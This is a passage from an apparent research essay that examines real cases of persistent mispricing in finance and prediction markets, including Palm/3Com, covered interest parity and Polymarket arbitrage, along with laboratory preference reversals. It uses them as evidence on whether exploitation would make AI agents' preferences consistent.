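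But the withdrawals cause little of the price drop in this example. If arbitrageurs could always top their funds back up to $20 million, the price would still fall to $80 million. If they couldn't replace their losses but faced no withdrawals, it would fall to $77.1 million. The withdrawals lower it by less than another $1 million. They matter much more when investors react more strongly to losses. If a were 3, so that investors withdrew another $2 for every dollar lost, the arbitrageurs would have no money left and the price would fall to $60 million.

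Arbitrageurs who foresee this risk may hold back some cash. In the same example, they invest everything only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below about 35%. If it is 50%, they invest $17.4 million at date 1. This leaves them more to spend later, but it also widens the initial mispricing by letting the price fall to $87.4 million.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, arbitrageurs make money on average and usually push prices in the right direction. Shleifer and Vishny also accept that some funds can stop investors from withdrawing quickly, and that arbitrageurs with fresh money could step in. They expect this to help less in extreme cases, when most of the specialists in a market have already invested all they have. Lenders may also demand their money back before investors do. They give the example of US bank shares in 1990 and 1991, when many funds bought after a sharp fall, lost most of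 their money as prices kept falling, and had to sell before the recovery.

### A profitable company worth less than nothing

Palm is a clearer case in one respect, because there was a plan to bring its price into line within a year. On March 2, 2000, 3Com, a maker of computer networking equipment, sold the public about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made popular handheld computers. 3Com kept the other 95% and planned to give those shares to its own shareholders by the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

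Investors who wanted Palm could therefore buy it directly or buy 3Com, which came with Palm shares and everything else 3Com owned. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, compared the two at the end of the first day of trading:

| | Per 3Com share |
|---|---|
| Price of 3Com | $81.81 |
| Palm shares to come: 1.525 × $95.06 | $144.97 |
| Implied value of the rest of 3Com | −$63.16 |

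Over all of 3Com's shares, this comes to about −$22 billion for the rest of the company, even though 3Com was profitable and had more than $10 a share in cash and securities alone. A share can't be worth less than nothing, because its owner isn't liable for the company's debts. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* both covered the mispricing the next day.

On paper, a trader could buy 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181, borrow 152.5 shares of Palm and sell them for $14,497, leaving $6,316. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares to its shareholders, the trader could return them to the lender and keep the 3Com shares. Changes in investors' mood would matter much less than with Royal Dutch and Shell, because the trader would not have to buy Palm shares at the market price to repay the loan.

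Short sellers struggled to find Palm shares to borrow. Only about 23 million traded publicly, and 3Com couldn't legally lend its own 532 million because it had not registered them for public sale. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of the supply had generally agreed not to lend right after the sale. Individuals owned over half the traded shares, and the lending system was poorly set up to reach them. Short sellers also had no central market for borrowing shares, so they had to find lenders themselves. Because Palm's owners tended to sell quickly, a short seller could easily lose a loan and have to look for another.

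Traders who did find Palm shares to borrow paid high fees. *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024) analyzes records from one large broker, which show annual fees of about 25% from April 10 to May 9 and about 50% after that. A fee of 50% a year on a $30 share is about $1.25 a month.

Option prices suggest that betting against Palm had been even more expensive in March. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and a trader can combine options to bet against a share without borrowing it. On March 17, Palm traded at $55.25, but someone who bet against it using options that ran until August effectively sold it for only $43.57. At that price, Lamont and Thaler calculate, the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share, compared with about −$16 at Palm's market price. Nearly all of the apparent profit was therefore out of reach.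 (Lamont did make some money in the few moments when option prices left a gap, but he and Thaler suspect that a few million dollars of trading would have closed it.)

The gap shrank as more shares became available to borrow. Short sellers had sold 19% of Palm's publicly traded shares at the first count after the sale, 45% a month later, and eventually 148%. The figure can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. Each short sale supplied another share to eager buyers, and Palm's price fell relative to 3Com's.

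By May 8, the implied value of the rest of 3Com had risen from −$63.16 to −$5.49 a share. That evening, 3Com announced that the tax authorities had approved its plan and that it would hand out the Palm shares on July 27, months earlier than expected. The next day 3Com rose from $43.69 to $48.25 and Palm fell from $32.25 to $29.13, so the implied value rose to $3.83 after 47 trading days below zero.

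Palm was an extreme case, but not the only one. Lamont and Thaler found 18 sales of this kind between 1996 and 2000, and in six of them the parent company was clearly worth less than the shares in the subsidiary that it was about to hand out. All six involved technology companies.

### Were the prices really inconsistent?

Cherkes and colleagues argue that the market valued Palm sensibly. On their account, a Palm share that investors could lend was worth more than one held by 3Com, because its owner could collect lending fees. Suppose a Palm share costs $100 and earns $28 in fees over the year before 3Com hands out its shares. The same share inside 3Com is then worth about $72. 3Com might also have cancelled its plan to hand out the shares. In an earlier study of 84 cases where a parent company seemed to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary, the gap never closed in 30% of the cases.

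They support this with the way the two prices moved. If 3Com's Palm shares were as valuable as the traded ones, a $1 rise in Palm's price should have added about $1.50 to 3Com's. In the weeks before the May announcement, it added only about 90 cents on average. Afterward it added $1.30, as one would expect once investors knew they would soon receive the shares.

Lending fees explain why someone who could lend Palm shares might pay a high price for them, but not why anyone else would. Lamont and Thaler point out that somebody always has to own the shares without lending them. If a borrower sells a share, the new buyer is now in that position. At the peak, such investors held $2.5 billion of Palm, although they could have got the same shares more cheaply by buying 3Com.

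Cherkes and colleagues reply that these investors may have doubted that 3Com would go through with the plan. In their example for March 21, buying Palm directly makes sense for someone who sees a 30% chance of cancellation and thinks it would destroy 57% of the value of Palm shares held through 3Com. They admit that an outside observer may not find such beliefs reasonable. A loss that large does seem hard to believe, so at least some buyers were probably making a mistake. But lending fees and doubts about the plan probably explain a good part of the gap.

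The same difficulty comes up with a single agent. Its preferences may look circular to an outsider because it distinguishes between two options that look identical to the outsider. To make money, a trader has to find out which differences this agent cares about, whether or not Gustafsson would allow them.

### How far a market resembles an agent

Traders can profit from inconsistent prices, just as others can profit from an agent with circular preferences, but only if the profit is worth the cost and risk. In both cases here, the mispricing took almost no effort to find. Palm stayed mispriced because its shares were expensive to borrow, and Royal Dutch and Shell stayed mispriced because arbitrageurs risked having to close their positions before the prices converged. This matters for the argument that AI will make exploitation cheap, because faster search would not have created more Palm shares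 to borrow or let LTCM hold its position longer.

But a market price comes from the trades of many people, and a market, like Bales's company board, can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. One investor might buy Palm at $95 because she expects handheld computers to become hugely popular, while another buys 3Com at $82 because he thinks the whole company is a bargain. Both can have coherent preferences. The two companies do seem to have attracted somewhat different investors. In the first few weeks, about 19% of Palm's publicly traded shares changed hands each day, compared with less than 5% of 3Com's, according to Lamont and Thaler. So a long-lived mispricing doesn't show that any one agent stayed inconsistent despite losing money.

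A money pump also takes money from the same agent again and again, whereas someone who bought Palm at $95 overpaid once and may have avoided a loss by selling to another enthusiast. Someone who bought Royal Dutch when it was 10% too expensive, and sold it when it was still 10% too expensive, lost nothing on the gap itself but got about 9% less in dividends for their money than they would have at the correct price. People learn little from losses that are small or fall on a different person each time, while an agent that has paid 50 cents for the same swap forty times is more likely to notice.

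Noise-trader risk would also protect an agent much less than it protected the mispricing of Royal Dutch and Shell. An arbitrageur usually needs the inconsistency to shrink and loses money if it grows, whereas someone pumping an agent needs it to last, and the agent pays more for each swap if it grows. The exploiter also collects money on every trade, so they don't have to keep a large position open for years. Their main risk is that the agent stops partway through the cycle and leaves them holding something nobody else wants.

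Arbitrage pushes prices together even if no investor changes their mind, because buying the cheaper share raises its price and selling the more expensive one lowers it. Selling swaps to an agent doesn't directly change its preferences. They change only if the agent learns from the loss or someone modifies it.

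## Published stock anomalies and covered interest parity: what is left after discovery

People remember the Royal Dutch and Palm mispricings because they were extreme, so they are a poor guide to how much mispricing usually remains once skilled traders know about it. Finance journals offer a larger sample. Since the 1970s, researchers have published a couple of hundred anomalies, patterns in which some public fact about companies predicts which shares will do better. For example, companies that invest heavily have tended to have lower returns afterward. Many traders learn of a pattern around the time it is published, so comparing returns before and after publication shows the effect of that knowledge.

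### What happens to an anomaly after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, compared the returns on 97 predictors from 80 studies over three periods: the years covered by the original study, the time between the end of its data and its publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication, up to 2013. For most predictors, they measured the return from buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and selling short the fifth predicted to do worst.

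The middle period helps separate the effect of luck from the effect of trading. Researchers who test enough variables will find some that predicted past returns by chance, and these should stop predicting returns as soon as the original data end. If the extra return is a fair reward for holding riskier shares, publication should not change it, because investors have no reason to trade differently. But if the shares are mispriced, the extra return should fall once traders act on the study.

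| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.58% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

(The estimated falls don't quite match the averages because they come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns.)

McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26% to luck, since some traders probably knew about the patterns before publication. They attribute at least 32 percentage points to trading by people who learned from the published work. Short selling of the supposedly overpriced stocks also increased after publication. The fall after publication is still 53% when they remove anything that affected all the predictors in the same month. They check this because trading became cheaper over the same decades, which could have weakened every anomaly at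 once.

Returns declined slowly. In the first year after the original data ended, they were about the same as before. The largest falls came in the third and fourth years after publication, although McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for single years are rough.

Predictors based on stocks that were expensive or risky to trade had higher returns after publication than other predictors. These stocks were typically those of small companies, or of companies whose share prices moved a lot for reasons unrelated to their industry. The same predictors had also earned more before publication, which suggests that some traders already knew about the patterns and had been exploiting the ones that were cheaper to trade on.

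### Luck, learning and the cost of borrowing shares

Some researchers doubt that there was much real mispricing to begin with. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) write that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) disputes this. If the published returns were mostly luck, they should drop within months of the end of the original data, but they took about ten years to fall by half. The paper attributes 38 percentage points of that 50% decline to a real fall in expected returns, which leaves about 12 for bias.

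Another challenge is that publication may not matter. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to generate 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using theory. They selected the ratios that seemed to predict returns in the same years as 200 published predictors, then compared how both groups performed afterward. The published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ratios kept 51%.

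If ratios found by a blind search lost as much of their returns as published ones, academic journals may have contributed less to the decline than McLean and Pontiff thought. But traders could still have caused it. The strongest mined ratios had the same themes as published research, including investment and share issues, and traders can also search company accounts by computer. The timing is also consistent with improved information and cheaper trading. The ratios that worked best from 1963 to 1980 kept their full returns on average from 1981 to 2004, but those returns then fell to 40% of their original level.

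In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2018) studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found that returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. Traders in Frankfurt or Tokyo can read the same journals, so knowing about an anomaly doesn't seem to be enough to shrink it. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to arbitrage keep markets separate. Luck might explain part of the difference, since it would inflate returns mainly in the country where researchers found the pattern, usually the US. But it can't easily explain why the patterns appear abroad at all.

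Whatever caused the decline, traders can now earn very little from these anomalies. In *Zeroing in on the expected returns of anomalies*, Chen and Velikov estimate that the average anomaly yields about 0.04% a month after ordinary trading costs, but before the fees for borrowing shares to sell short.

Those fees seem to take the rest. In *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs*, Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet (2025) find that 162 anomalies earned an average of 0.14% a month before borrowing fees and −0.01% after them. The profit came almost entirely from shares that were expensive to borrow. Without the 12% of observations with fees above 1% a year, the anomalies weren't profitable even before fees. In a 2023 draft, Muravyev and colleagues note that most of their data postdate the original studies, so luck should matter little. Palm was therefore an extreme example of a common kind of mispricing,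 one that anyone can see but that costs about as much to exploit as it pays.

High fees and mispricing could occur together for some other reason, such as both being common among risky companies. A US regulatory experiment helps rule this out. Regulators relaxed the limits on short selling for a nearly random set of stocks, and Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2020), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, found that 11 well-known anomalies became weaker among those stocks. But the experiment doesn't explain why anyone keeps holding the overpriced shares. Muravyev and colleagues leave that question open, and it was hard to answer for Palm too.

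### A currency trade with almost no risk

Anomaly trades can lose money for years, so some of the leftover return may still be a reward for risk. Currency markets provide a cleaner test. Covered interest parity is the rule that borrowing dollars directly should cost the same as borrowing another currency and converting the loan into dollars. "Covered" means that, on the day the trade begins, the trader signs a forward contract that fixes the exchange rate for converting the money back at a later date.

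Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar buys 100 yen today, the interest rate is 3% in dollars and 1% in yen, and a one-year forward contract exchanges 97.82 yen for a dollar. A trader can then do the following:

1. Borrow $1,000,000, which means owing $1,030,000 in a year.
2. Exchange the dollars for ¥100 million and lend them at 1%, to get back ¥101 million.
3. Sign a forward contract today to exchange the ¥101 million for $1,032,509 in a year.

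The trader makes $2,509 without using any money of their own or taking a view on where the yen is going. This is about 0.25% of the amount borrowed, or 25 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The profit disappears only if the forward price satisfies

F = S × (1 + r¥)/(1 + r$)

where S is today's exchange rate in yen per dollar and the two r's are the interest rates. Here F should be about 98.06. At 97.82, the market has two interest rates for the same dollars, 3% for borrowing them directly and 3.25% for lending them by way of yen.

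Until 2007 the largest currencies obeyed this rule almost exactly. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2018), in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, measured the gap between the direct dollar rate and the rate by way of another currency. These are some of their averages for three-month loans, in basis points a year:

| | 2000–2006 | 2007–2009 | 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen | −1.3 | −13.8 | −24.6 |
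| Euro | 2.0 | −27.7 | −31.2 |
| Danish krone | −1.5 | −63.1 | −59.7 |
| Australian dollar | −2.0 | 0.1 | 5.3 |

A negative number means the trade in the example makes money before costs, and a positive one means the reverse trade does. Gaps were unsurprising during the financial crisis, when banks were short of dollars and afraid of each other. But from 2010 to 2016, the gap still averaged 24 basis points in absolute value across ten major currencies, even though the market for currency forwards and similar contracts turned over about $3 trillion a day.

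The rates in the table are for unsecured loans between banks, so they may include extra interest for the risk that the borrower fails. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with one-week loans backed by government bonds. On profitable days, the trade earned between 11 and 19 basis points a year after most trading costs, depending on the currency. The yen trade was profitable on 93% of days.

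A one-week trade also avoids the problem in Shleifer and Vishny's model, where arbitrageurs have to sell before prices converge. The trader knows the exact payoff at the start and holds the position for only a week.

### What a bank charges for space on its balance sheet

The banks that could do this trade most cheaply knew about it, and before the crisis they kept the gap close to zero. Du and colleagues argue that new regulations then made the trade expensive. An international rule called the leverage ratio requires a bank to have capital, meaning money from shareholders, equal to at least 3% of everything it holds, however safe the holdings are.

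The trade in the example adds $1 million to the bank's balance sheet, so it ties up $30,000 of capital. If shareholders expect a 10% annual return, the trade has to earn $3,000, but it earns only $2,509. By this rough calculation, a bank needs a gap of 3% × 10% = 30 basis points before such a trade is worth doing. The largest US banks need 5–6% capital rather than 3%, so they would need a gap of at least 50 basis points.

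The timing of the gap is better evidence. Banks report their leverage at the end of each quarter, and since 2015 many European banks have had to calculate it from what they hold on that day. A one-week contract signed in mid-March ends before the reporting date, while one signed in the last week of March is still on the books. Du and colleagues found that the one-week gap jumps exactly one week before the quarter ends, and the one-month gap exactly one month before. From 2015 on, the one-week jump was around 40 basis points larger than in the years before. The gap on three-month contracts, which always cover a reporting date, shows no such jump. Traders know no less in the last week of March than in the week before, so it is hard to see what besides the reporting rules could cause this pattern.

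Hedge funds don't have to meet the banks' capital rules, but they would need to borrow ten or twenty times their own money to make such a small gap attractive, and they borrow it from those same banks. Institutions that already own a lot of foreign currency are in a better position. In June 2016 the Reserve Bank of Australia held over half of its foreign currency assets in yen and had swapped more than 90% of them into other currencies. So some of the profit went to institutions that could collect it cheaply, but they didn't trade enough to close the gap.

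The gap opens when investors push the prices apart. Du and colleagues point to investors such as Japanese life insurers, which buy US bonds and sell dollars forward to protect themselves against a fall in the dollar. If demand for the opposite contract were equal, the gap would be zero however much balance sheets cost. Banks' costs only determine how far the insurers can push prices before a bank finds it worthwhile to trade against them. The exploitation threshold plays the same role for an agent with circular preferences.

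Shin (2026), in *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, still finds persistent deviations in government bonds across about eleven currencies, using data up to June 2025. When financial conditions are tight, foreign bonds converted into dollars tend to pay more relative to US ones, as one would expect if arbitrageurs were short of funds. However, investors may accept less interest on US government bonds because they value the bonds' safety, so not all of this gap is profit that a trader could collect.

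*CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve* (Borner and Sorg, 2026) also finds that parity keeps failing for the dollar and the Swiss franc. The distortions around reporting dates have weakened since 2022, which Borner and Sorg say is consistent with recent changes in regulation. In December 2026, *Tensions rise over FX forwards pricing* (Parsons, 2026) reported that capital costs were still weighing heavily on the balance sheets of banks that deal in these contracts.

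### How fast mispricing shrinks, and where it stops

Returns on published stock anomalies fell by a bit more than half, on average, over the roughly 13 years that McLean and Pontiff could follow them after publication. Some of the remaining returns persisted because traders were slow to learn about the pattern, and some because traders knew about it but found it too expensive to exploit. The work on borrowing fees suggests that the second reason now explains most of what is left.

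Covered interest parity gives a floor for the gap that remains after discovery. Every bank knew the formula, so the search cost F in the model of the exploiter was practically zero, and the trade carried almost no risk. The remaining gap was close to c, the cost of each trade, which was mostly the price of capital. Before 2007, when c was tiny, the gap was usually only a few basis points. This is good evidence for Omohundro's claim that exploitation can force consistency, provided it is cheap enough.

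But the gap opened again when costs rose, although traders still knew how to do the trade. Arbitrage had kept the prices close without removing whatever pushed them apart. An AI system that avoided inconsistent choices only because others were ready to exploit them might also start making them again once exploitation became expensive. A system that had rewritten its preferences, as Omohundro expected, would not have that reason to go back.

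## Polymarket: inconsistent probabilities under automated arbitrage

Arbitrage keeps probabilities consistent on a prediction market, as it does interest rates in currency markets. People bet on questions such as who will win an election, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. If the probabilities of the possible outcomes don't sum to 1, a trader can make a Dutch book against the market. Many of the traders looking for these opportunities are computer programs.

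The two leading prediction markets are Polymarket, which settles trades on a public blockchain, and Kalshi, which a US regulator oversees. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that customers traded about $142 billion on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026. But trading is uneven, and *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that orders on financial questions can still move prices a lot on both platforms.

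### How a $1 share becomes a probability

A YES share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share does the reverse. Someone who thinks the event has a 65% chance expects a YES share to pay 65 cents on average, so they expect to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. As people with different opinions trade, the price settles at something like their joint estimate.

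Suppose, with invented prices, that a football match has three possible results:

| Result | Price of a YES share |
|---|---|
| Home win | $0.45 |
| Draw | $0.20 |
| Away win | $0.30 |
| Total | $0.95 |

Exactly one of these shares will pay $1, so a trader who buys all three makes 5 cents whatever happens. Each of the three sellers may have sensible beliefs, but together they are sure to lose. If the YES prices added up to $1.05 instead, the trader could buy the three NO shares for about $3.00 − $1.05 = $1.95 and collect $2, because two of them would pay $1 each.

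Fees can take most of the profit from a 5-cent gap. Polymarket charged no trading fees in the period that the largest study covers, but *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that Kalshi's standard fee for C shares at price p is 0.07 × C × p × (1 − p) dollars. On 100 sets of the three shares, this comes to $4.33, which leaves 67 cents of the $5 profit. The trader also has to buy all three shares before any prices change.

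*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues that prices on these platforms are discounted probabilities, because a buyer's money stays locked up until the event is settled. If traders want a return of 4% a year, a guaranteed $1 in a year is worth about 96 cents today. YES prices that add up to 96 cents are then consistent, although they look like a Dutch book.

### An estimate of $40 million

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied Polymarket questions that closed between April 1, 2024 and April 1, 2025, a period that includes the US presidential election. They distinguish arbitrage within one market, where the platform itself lists the possible outcomes together, from arbitrage across separate markets that are logically linked. They went through 86 million bids, looking for accounts that had assembled a set of shares for less than it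 was certain to pay, or had sold one for more. Their estimates come to about $40 million in profit:

| Source of the profit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| YES and NO shares on a single outcome | $10.6 million |
| All the outcomes of one market | $29.0 million |
| Two logically linked markets | $0.1 million |

*Non-Convex Market Makers* (2026) describes the $40 million as the reward for enforcing logical consistency "across markets", but nearly all of it came from arbitrage within single markets. Arbitrage between linked markets brought in about $95,000, or a quarter of one percent of the total.

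The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 per transaction. The top ten accounts together made $8.2 million, roughly a fifth of the total. Saguillo and colleagues think the number of trades suggests bots. A few single trades also made large profits. In one, a user bought YES and NO shares on the same outcome for less than 2 cents each and made $58,983.

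The total is probably much too high, because the method treats purchases up to about an hour apart as one arbitrage. Suppose someone buys YES at 40 cents, the price rises to 50 cents, and half an hour later they buy NO at 50 cents. They have locked in a profit of 10 cents by taking a gamble that paid off, even though the prices were never inconsistent.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used much stricter criteria. They counted a profit only if the trader completed a full set of shares within ten minutes, or bought shares and exchanged them within about ten seconds using Polymarket's tool for such exchanges. For the same twelve months they found $291,424, about 1% of what Saguillo and colleagues attribute to markets with several outcomes. The strict criteria miss some real arbitrage, such as sets that leave out a hopeless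 candidate to save money, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

### YES and NO on the same question

Gebele and colleagues left out the $10.6 million category altogether, because Polymarket's software rules out that kind of inconsistency. It treats an offer to buy YES at 40 cents as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents, since the two amount to the same bet. The cheapest NO share on sale therefore costs $1 minus the highest bid for YES, which means that

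cheapest YES + cheapest NO = $1 + (cheapest YES − highest bid for YES)

The bracket can't stay negative, because the software matches any offer to sell YES for less than another person is bidding. Gebele and colleagues checked this by recording 308 million messages from Polymarket over a week in May 2026. The YES and NO sides mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated errors in the data feed. So most of the $10.6 million probably went to people who bought the two sides at different moments, including dealers who bid on both and waited for sellers.

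In *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets*, a UCLA master's thesis, Yang (2026) examined 75 million snapshots of the offers on 173 games in February and March 2026. The two sides of a bet together cost less than their guaranteed payout on only 37 occasions. Thirty of these came after the game had ended, when old offers remained but hardly anyone was still trading. The other seven lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. A trader with $100 for each could have made $210 in total.

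But Yang's program checked each market only once every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so the median mostly reflects the time between snapshots. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026), which uses the same data, points out that a gap may have closed immediately after the snapshot that caught it, and that the program would have missed many shorter gaps. Gebele and colleagues' test suggests that some of the seven may have been data errors.

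Contradictions between YES and NO prices were extremely rare, and arbitrage explains little of that consistency. An AI system could get the same kind of consistency without first losing a bet, by estimating the probability of rain and subtracting it from one to get the probability of no rain.

### The same contradiction with and without a quick exit

People trade each result of a football match separately, so the software doesn't force the three prices to add up to $1. It takes arbitrage to correct a total above or below $1, and Polymarket has made one of those two corrections easier.

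Consider a trader who holds a NO share on the home win and another on the draw. These pay exactly as much as $1 in cash plus a YES share on the away win:

| Result | NO on home win + NO on draw | $1 + YES on away win |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | $1 | $1 |
| Draw | $1 | $1 |
| Away win | $2 | $2 |

Polymarket's tool lets the trader swap the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share. If the NO shares were too cheap, the trader can collect much of the profit in seconds and reuse the money. No tool does the reverse swap, so someone who buys all three YES shares for 95 cents normally has to hold them until after the match.

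Gebele and colleagues compared the two directions in a sample of hours between April 14 and May 19, 2026. They found 2,098 episodes in which YES shares were too cheap and only 36 in which NO shares were. Of the 624 episodes whose duration they analyzed, 366 lasted more than 50 minutes. Traders had also made far more money where they could exit quickly. In records through the end of 2025, they made $1.09 million in profit with the tool, compared with $32,000 from complete sets they held until the result.

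Finding either kind of gap takes the same arithmetic on the same public prices, so the effort of searching can't explain the difference. How long the money stays locked up can explain it, just as the cost of bank capital could in the currency trade. The comparison isn't an experiment, but both kinds of gap occur on the same platform and in the same events, which leaves few other explanations. Some of the 2,098 episodes may not be mistakes, since traders who want a return while they wait would keep the total slightly below $1.

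Competition reduced the profit where traders could exit quickly. The median conversion earned about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents over the following year and a half, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Ten addresses took around three quarters of the profit.

### Links that someone has to notice

Polymarket lists the possible winners of an election together, so a program can add up their prices without interpreting the question. Polymarket does not link separate markets whose answers constrain each other.

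Yang gives an example from basketball. One market pays if the Cleveland Cavaliers beat the Orlando Magic. Another pays on "Magic +1.5", which means that the Magic win or lose by a single point. A trader who buys both is certain to get at least $1:

| Result | Cavaliers to win | Magic +1.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavaliers win by 2 or more | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Cavaliers win by 1 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
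| Magic win | $0 | $1 | $1 |

If the two cost 97 cents together, the trader makes at least 3 cents. Yang found 290 such episodes before or during games, compared with the seven between the two sides of one bet. The 290 episodes lasted a median of 16 seconds, and most came near the end of a game, when a single basket can change the odds sharply.

The 290 episodes offered little profit. In 77% of them, too few shares were on sale at the quoted price for a trader to spend $100, and the typical quantity was about 15 shares. The median profit was 40 cents. A trader who caught every episode with $100 each time would have made $560 in a month. The $2 payout never occurred.

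Basketball bets follow a fixed pattern, so a short program can find the links between them. Political questions are written in ordinary language, so Saguillo and colleagues used a distilled version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 to read them. They took 305 markets about the 2024 US election, which make 46,360 pairs, and asked the model to list every combination of answers that could occur for each pair. Two markets with three outcomes each have nine combinations, and if some of those can't occur, the markets are linked.

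The model marked 1,576 pairs as linked. An automatic check for links that could guarantee a profit left 374, and the researchers read those and kept 13. Many of the rejected pairs were only loosely connected, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. In others, the model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college, or the Senate with the House.

The $95,000 comes from 13 pairs of markets in one election, so it doesn't measure how much traders made from linked markets across Polymarket. The search also excluded pairs with different topics or closing dates. But the opportunities it did find were small, with the best ones in a typical pair worth around $100 at the volumes available. Both studies therefore suggest that thin trading limits this kind of arbitrage even after someone has found the link.

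### One event, two platforms

Prices for the same event can also differ across platforms. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, used language models to look for matches among over 100,000 events from ten platforms. They found that about 6% had a counterpart, or an event closely related by logic, on another platform. Prices for matching events typically differed by 2–4% after trading costs, even in the busiest markets.

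Before the 2024 presidential election, the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket differed from Kalshi's by about 3 cents on average and at times by 7 cents. Traders had put billions of dollars into these two markets, and anyone could see both prices. But an arbitrageur had to pay in full on both platforms and leave the money there, because neither accepts a bet on the other as collateral. The law also restricted many customers to one platform.

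The bets weren't quite the same, either. Polymarket would pay when the major news networks called the election, while Kalshi would pay on the inauguration. Someone who bought YES on Trump at Kalshi and NO at Polymarket would have lost both bets if the networks had declared him the winner and he had not taken office. The two sites' bets on New York's daily high temperature also differ, because Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. As with Palm and 3Com, two prices that look inconsistent may be for slightly different things.

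Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who always picked the matching pair with the highest yield and held it until the result. The trader made 1,219% in 800 days from 15 trades. The strategy may work only for small stakes, since professional traders would presumably have closed the gaps if it worked with large sums. The simulation also assumes that every platform pays out.

Polymarket's probabilities can also differ from those implied by ordinary financial markets. *Who Wins and Who Loses In Prediction Markets?* (Akey et al., 2026) compares Polymarket bets on Bitcoin and Ethereum with probabilities derived from option prices. The two broadly agreed, with the largest gaps for extreme price moves and in volatile markets.

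### What AI traders change

AI is making linked questions easier to find. The matching by Gebele and Matthes took about 200 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a modest amount for current systems. *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that sorts Kalshi's questions by topic and proposes connections between them. The researchers have since run it on eight months of listings from 2026. Most of these connections are economic rather than strictly logical, so they give a trader a good guess but not a sure profit.

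Ordinary investors can now use such agents too. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting its customers' AI agents trade on Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). *Prediction Arena* (2026) gives AI models real money to trade on both Kalshi and Polymarket. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed past Kalshi trading for several automated traders and found that those that ignored costs could lose money through fees and losing bets. The only language model it tested, GPT-4.1 nano, was small and already old. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that language models differ widely in how consistent their forecasts are, so AI traders can also be on the losing side of a Dutch book.

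As with Palm and Royal Dutch, better search removes only one of the obstacles. It should matter most for links that are hard to spot but easy to trade on, and nobody has yet measured how many of those there are. If an AI system had to offer bets on its beliefs to traders like these, they would quickly make money from it if it gave the candidates in one election probabilities that added up to 95%. They would have much less reason to look for, or trade on, an inconsistency between its forecast for the election and its forecast for something else.

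## People: money pumps in the laboratory and in supermarket records

The forecast about AI depends on how losses affect a single agent rather than a market price. Economists have tested this on people by finding volunteers with inconsistent preferences and using money pumps to take their money. They have also used supermarket records to work out how much someone could take from ordinary shoppers, though nobody is actually exploiting them this way.

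### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The laboratory experiments use a pattern called preference reversal. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) offered 175 students two bets:

- The safer bet: an 81% chance of £4, worth £3.24 on average.
- The long shot: a 19% chance of £18, worth £3.42 on average.

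The students answered questions that established the lowest price they would accept for each bet, and later chose between the two. Of the 76 who chose the safer bet, 49 had asked a higher price for the long shot, but only 10 of the 99 who chose the long shot had asked more for the safer bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) first reported this pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They think people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but not far enough. This inflates the price of the long shot most, because £18 needs a much bigger adjustment than £4. People choosing between the bets don't have to name a sum, so they have less reason to start from the prize.

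Economists were suspicious of the finding. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it in 1979 and ended up confirming it, according to Braga's review of the experiments, *Preference Reversal* (2003). Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

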